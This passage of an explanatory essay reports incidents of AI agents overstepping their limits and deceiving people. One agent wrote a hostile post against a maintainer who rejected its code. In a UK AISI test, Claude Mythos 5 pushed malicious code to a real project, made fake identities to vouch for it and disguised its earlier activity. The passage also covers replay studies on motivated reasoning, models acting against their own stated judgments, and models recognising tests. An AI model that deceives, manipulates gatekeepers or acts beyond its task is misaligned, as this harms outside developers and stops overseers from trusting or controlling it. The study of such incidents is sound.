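Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to coerce Shambaugh into changing his mind, while Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* calls the post retribution. Either motive could have much the same effect on other maintainers, since anyone who has seen such a post knows that a rejection might provoke another. Shambaugh didn't give in, and the agent later posted an apology.

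The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers. About a week after the attack, its operator came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. The operator claimed to have supervised it very little, and said they hadn't ordered the post or read it before it went up. But they also shared the agent's personality file, which contained instructions to hold strong opinions and not back down. If this account is true, a person made the agent combative and left it alone, and the agent chose the target and the method.

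Nobody has confirmed the account. Shambaugh thought the agent had most likely acted by itself, but he couldn't rule out that the operator directed it. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* uses the phrase "alleged AI agent" and notes that a social network for AI agents contained a lot of activity by humans posing as AI.

Shambaugh estimated on his blog that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had read its post rather than his. Although it had failed to persuade the gatekeeper, the agent had gained advocates among strangers without paying or befriending them. Shambaugh could publicise what had happened, but he had nobody to hold responsible because the operator was anonymous.

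### The invented supporters of Claude Mythos 5

A more serious case came in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, had models try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately left them connected to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and that in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth was a run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

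In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried methods within the rules, failed, and then submitted malicious code to a public software project whose developers were not involved in the test. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's findings, reports that Mythos 5 also emailed the maintainers while posing as a human user. After an outside developer warned them about the code, Mythos 5 created another false identity and used it to vouch for the change by email and endorse it in public.

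It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent told a maintainer, "I don’t think your warning is fair". The maintainer still refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never before seen its models manipulate real people in this way. AISI had not told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, and concluded that "deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task". A mistake by AISI probably contributed, because the instructions in some runs wrongly ruled out the intended solution and made honest success nearly impossible. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they could have solved the task properly.

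One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its old accounts. Other AI agents may be easier for an AI to recruit than people are. In this case, they were also less likely to object than the human developers.

### Who noticed and what ended the attempt

The outside developer was suspicious enough to run the code in an isolated environment before warning the maintainers. A maintainer then held out against what looked like the opinions of several people. This strongly supports the chokepoint view, because people recognized the danger and refused. But they also had a great advantage over the worker who books a hall for a pyramid scheme, since they could inspect all the code the agent was pressing them to accept.

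Their vigilance protected the project but didn't stop the agent. Nothing suggests that the developer's warning reached AISI, and the maintainers couldn't have known whom to contact. Agents had been acting out of bounds since 25 July, but AISI's security team didn't discover the problem until 28 July, when it noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI shut down all the runs within an hour and told GitHub, which helped notify the affected users. AISI published an account on 4 August. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who saw a lack of monitoring as the common failure in this and similar incidents.

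The worst run ended because Mythos 5 used up the amount of text that AISI had allowed it to process. It was still pressing the maintainers when it stopped. An agent with its own money might have bought more processing time and carried on, which is a reason to have someone else control an agent's budget.

AISI admits that the margin between success and failure was narrow in several cases, and that the outcome depended on human vigilance. If maintainers caught 95% of such attempts, an agent that tried 14 unrelated projects would have about an even chance of getting through at least once. GitHub could lower those odds by acting on the first report, if it could tell that the same agent was behind the later attempts.

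Officials don't always notice deception in time. Bot Mutiny also describes a test in which a Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide, and the police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. The tip put no pressure on anyone, but a police tip line depends on people's honesty, and police can't check a tip as quickly as a programmer can check code by running it.

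### What happened when researchers replayed the attack

Anthropic and AISI both reran the episode with simulated websites and people. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Anthropic's results, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays that started before it. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people, the rate fell to 13%. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 gave up by itself in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that the model develops a kind of "momentum".

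*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's replays. Agents on long tasks periodically condense their work into a summary and continue from it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

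At that stage, a direct prohibition made a large difference, while facts about the victim made none. This fits Anthropic's idea of momentum, because the reminder about harm worked only when it came early. But one team changed the model's reasoning and the other changed its summary, so timing may not be the whole explanation.

The researchers also stopped Mythos 5 at the same point and asked it about the attack. After about four additions to the summary, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. It attacked anyway when they let it continue. Five other models showed the same gap between answers and actions to varying degrees, although for three of them it shrank or disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. An overseer who relies on an agent's answers about right and wrong could easily approve an agent that later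 does what it said was wrong.

Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. It frequently argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that let Mythos 5 continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion allowed them to finish the task. This remains a hypothesis because they had no access to Anthropic's training records. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) presents the work as part of a wider investigation, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is to review the incident independently.

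### Whether newer models behave better

AISI also built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see how common this behavior was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task, and the main reason it gave when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
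| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither model attacked, but Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it thought an attack would be wrong or not allowed, while GPT-5.5 mostly didn't expect one to work. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might well attack. OpenAI's later models attacked more often, and UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra also made fake identities to deceive developers. However, Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. It may have behaved worse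 because it believed, correctly, that nobody could get hurt.

Newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replays, where Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an unreleased research model began the attack 0% to 13% of the time. But these models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their ethics, and AISI can't tell whether they have better values or are better at recognizing tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about this.

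The starting point also matters for newer models. Mythos 5.1 almost never launched an attack in AISI's 100 challenges, but it often continued one when the researchers placed it partway through Mythos 5's attempt. Only Opus 5.5 consistently declined. An agent that takes over another's unfinished work may therefore continue a campaign against a gatekeeper that it would not have started.

AI agents being tested still sometimes deceive people outside the test. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes three events in October 2026 in which agents in another company's evaluation probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated staff. The agents reached no private data.

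### Pressure without selection for recruiting

Developers train agents such as Mythos 5 largely to complete tasks, and in these cases a person's refusal stood between an agent and a finished task. That was apparently enough. No ownership ban had shaped these agents, so a ban is not needed to explain the danger, and allowing AI to own assets wouldn't remove it. (Training on people's ratings may also have played a part, but nothing in the replays shows whether it did.)

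Neither agent could have used money to get past its gatekeeper honestly, because Matplotlib required a human to contribute the code, and no maintainer should accept malicious software at any price. But with a budget, the first agent could have paid somebody on RentAHuman to submit its change, and Mythos 5 could have hired real people to vouch for its code. Real people with long-standing accounts would have been harder to dismiss than identities created that week.

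A ban could still make such pressure more common, even if it didn't change what AI is like. Suppose an agent puts pressure on one in every 200 people whose approval it needs. If it can spend its own money and needs 20 approvals a year, that is one incident every ten years. If a ban raises the number of approvals to 400 a year, the same agent causes two incidents a year. Each extra approval also gives somebody a chance to notice what the agent is doing, so the number of incidents could rise while the number of successes fell.

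Selection for recruiting would also raise the success rate. The agents in these incidents were willing to manipulate people but not very good at it. One insulted the person it needed to persuade, and the other sent invented supporters to vouch for code that a stranger had already shown to be malicious. Training agents to complete tasks seems to be enough to make them willing to manipulate, and in the experiments with simulated jurors, training them to win people over made them much better at manipulation. An agent that was both willing and skilled would be much harder for gatekeepers to resist, especially those who can't test a claim by running code. For example, a planning officer who counts letters of support has no quick way to find out which of the writers exist.
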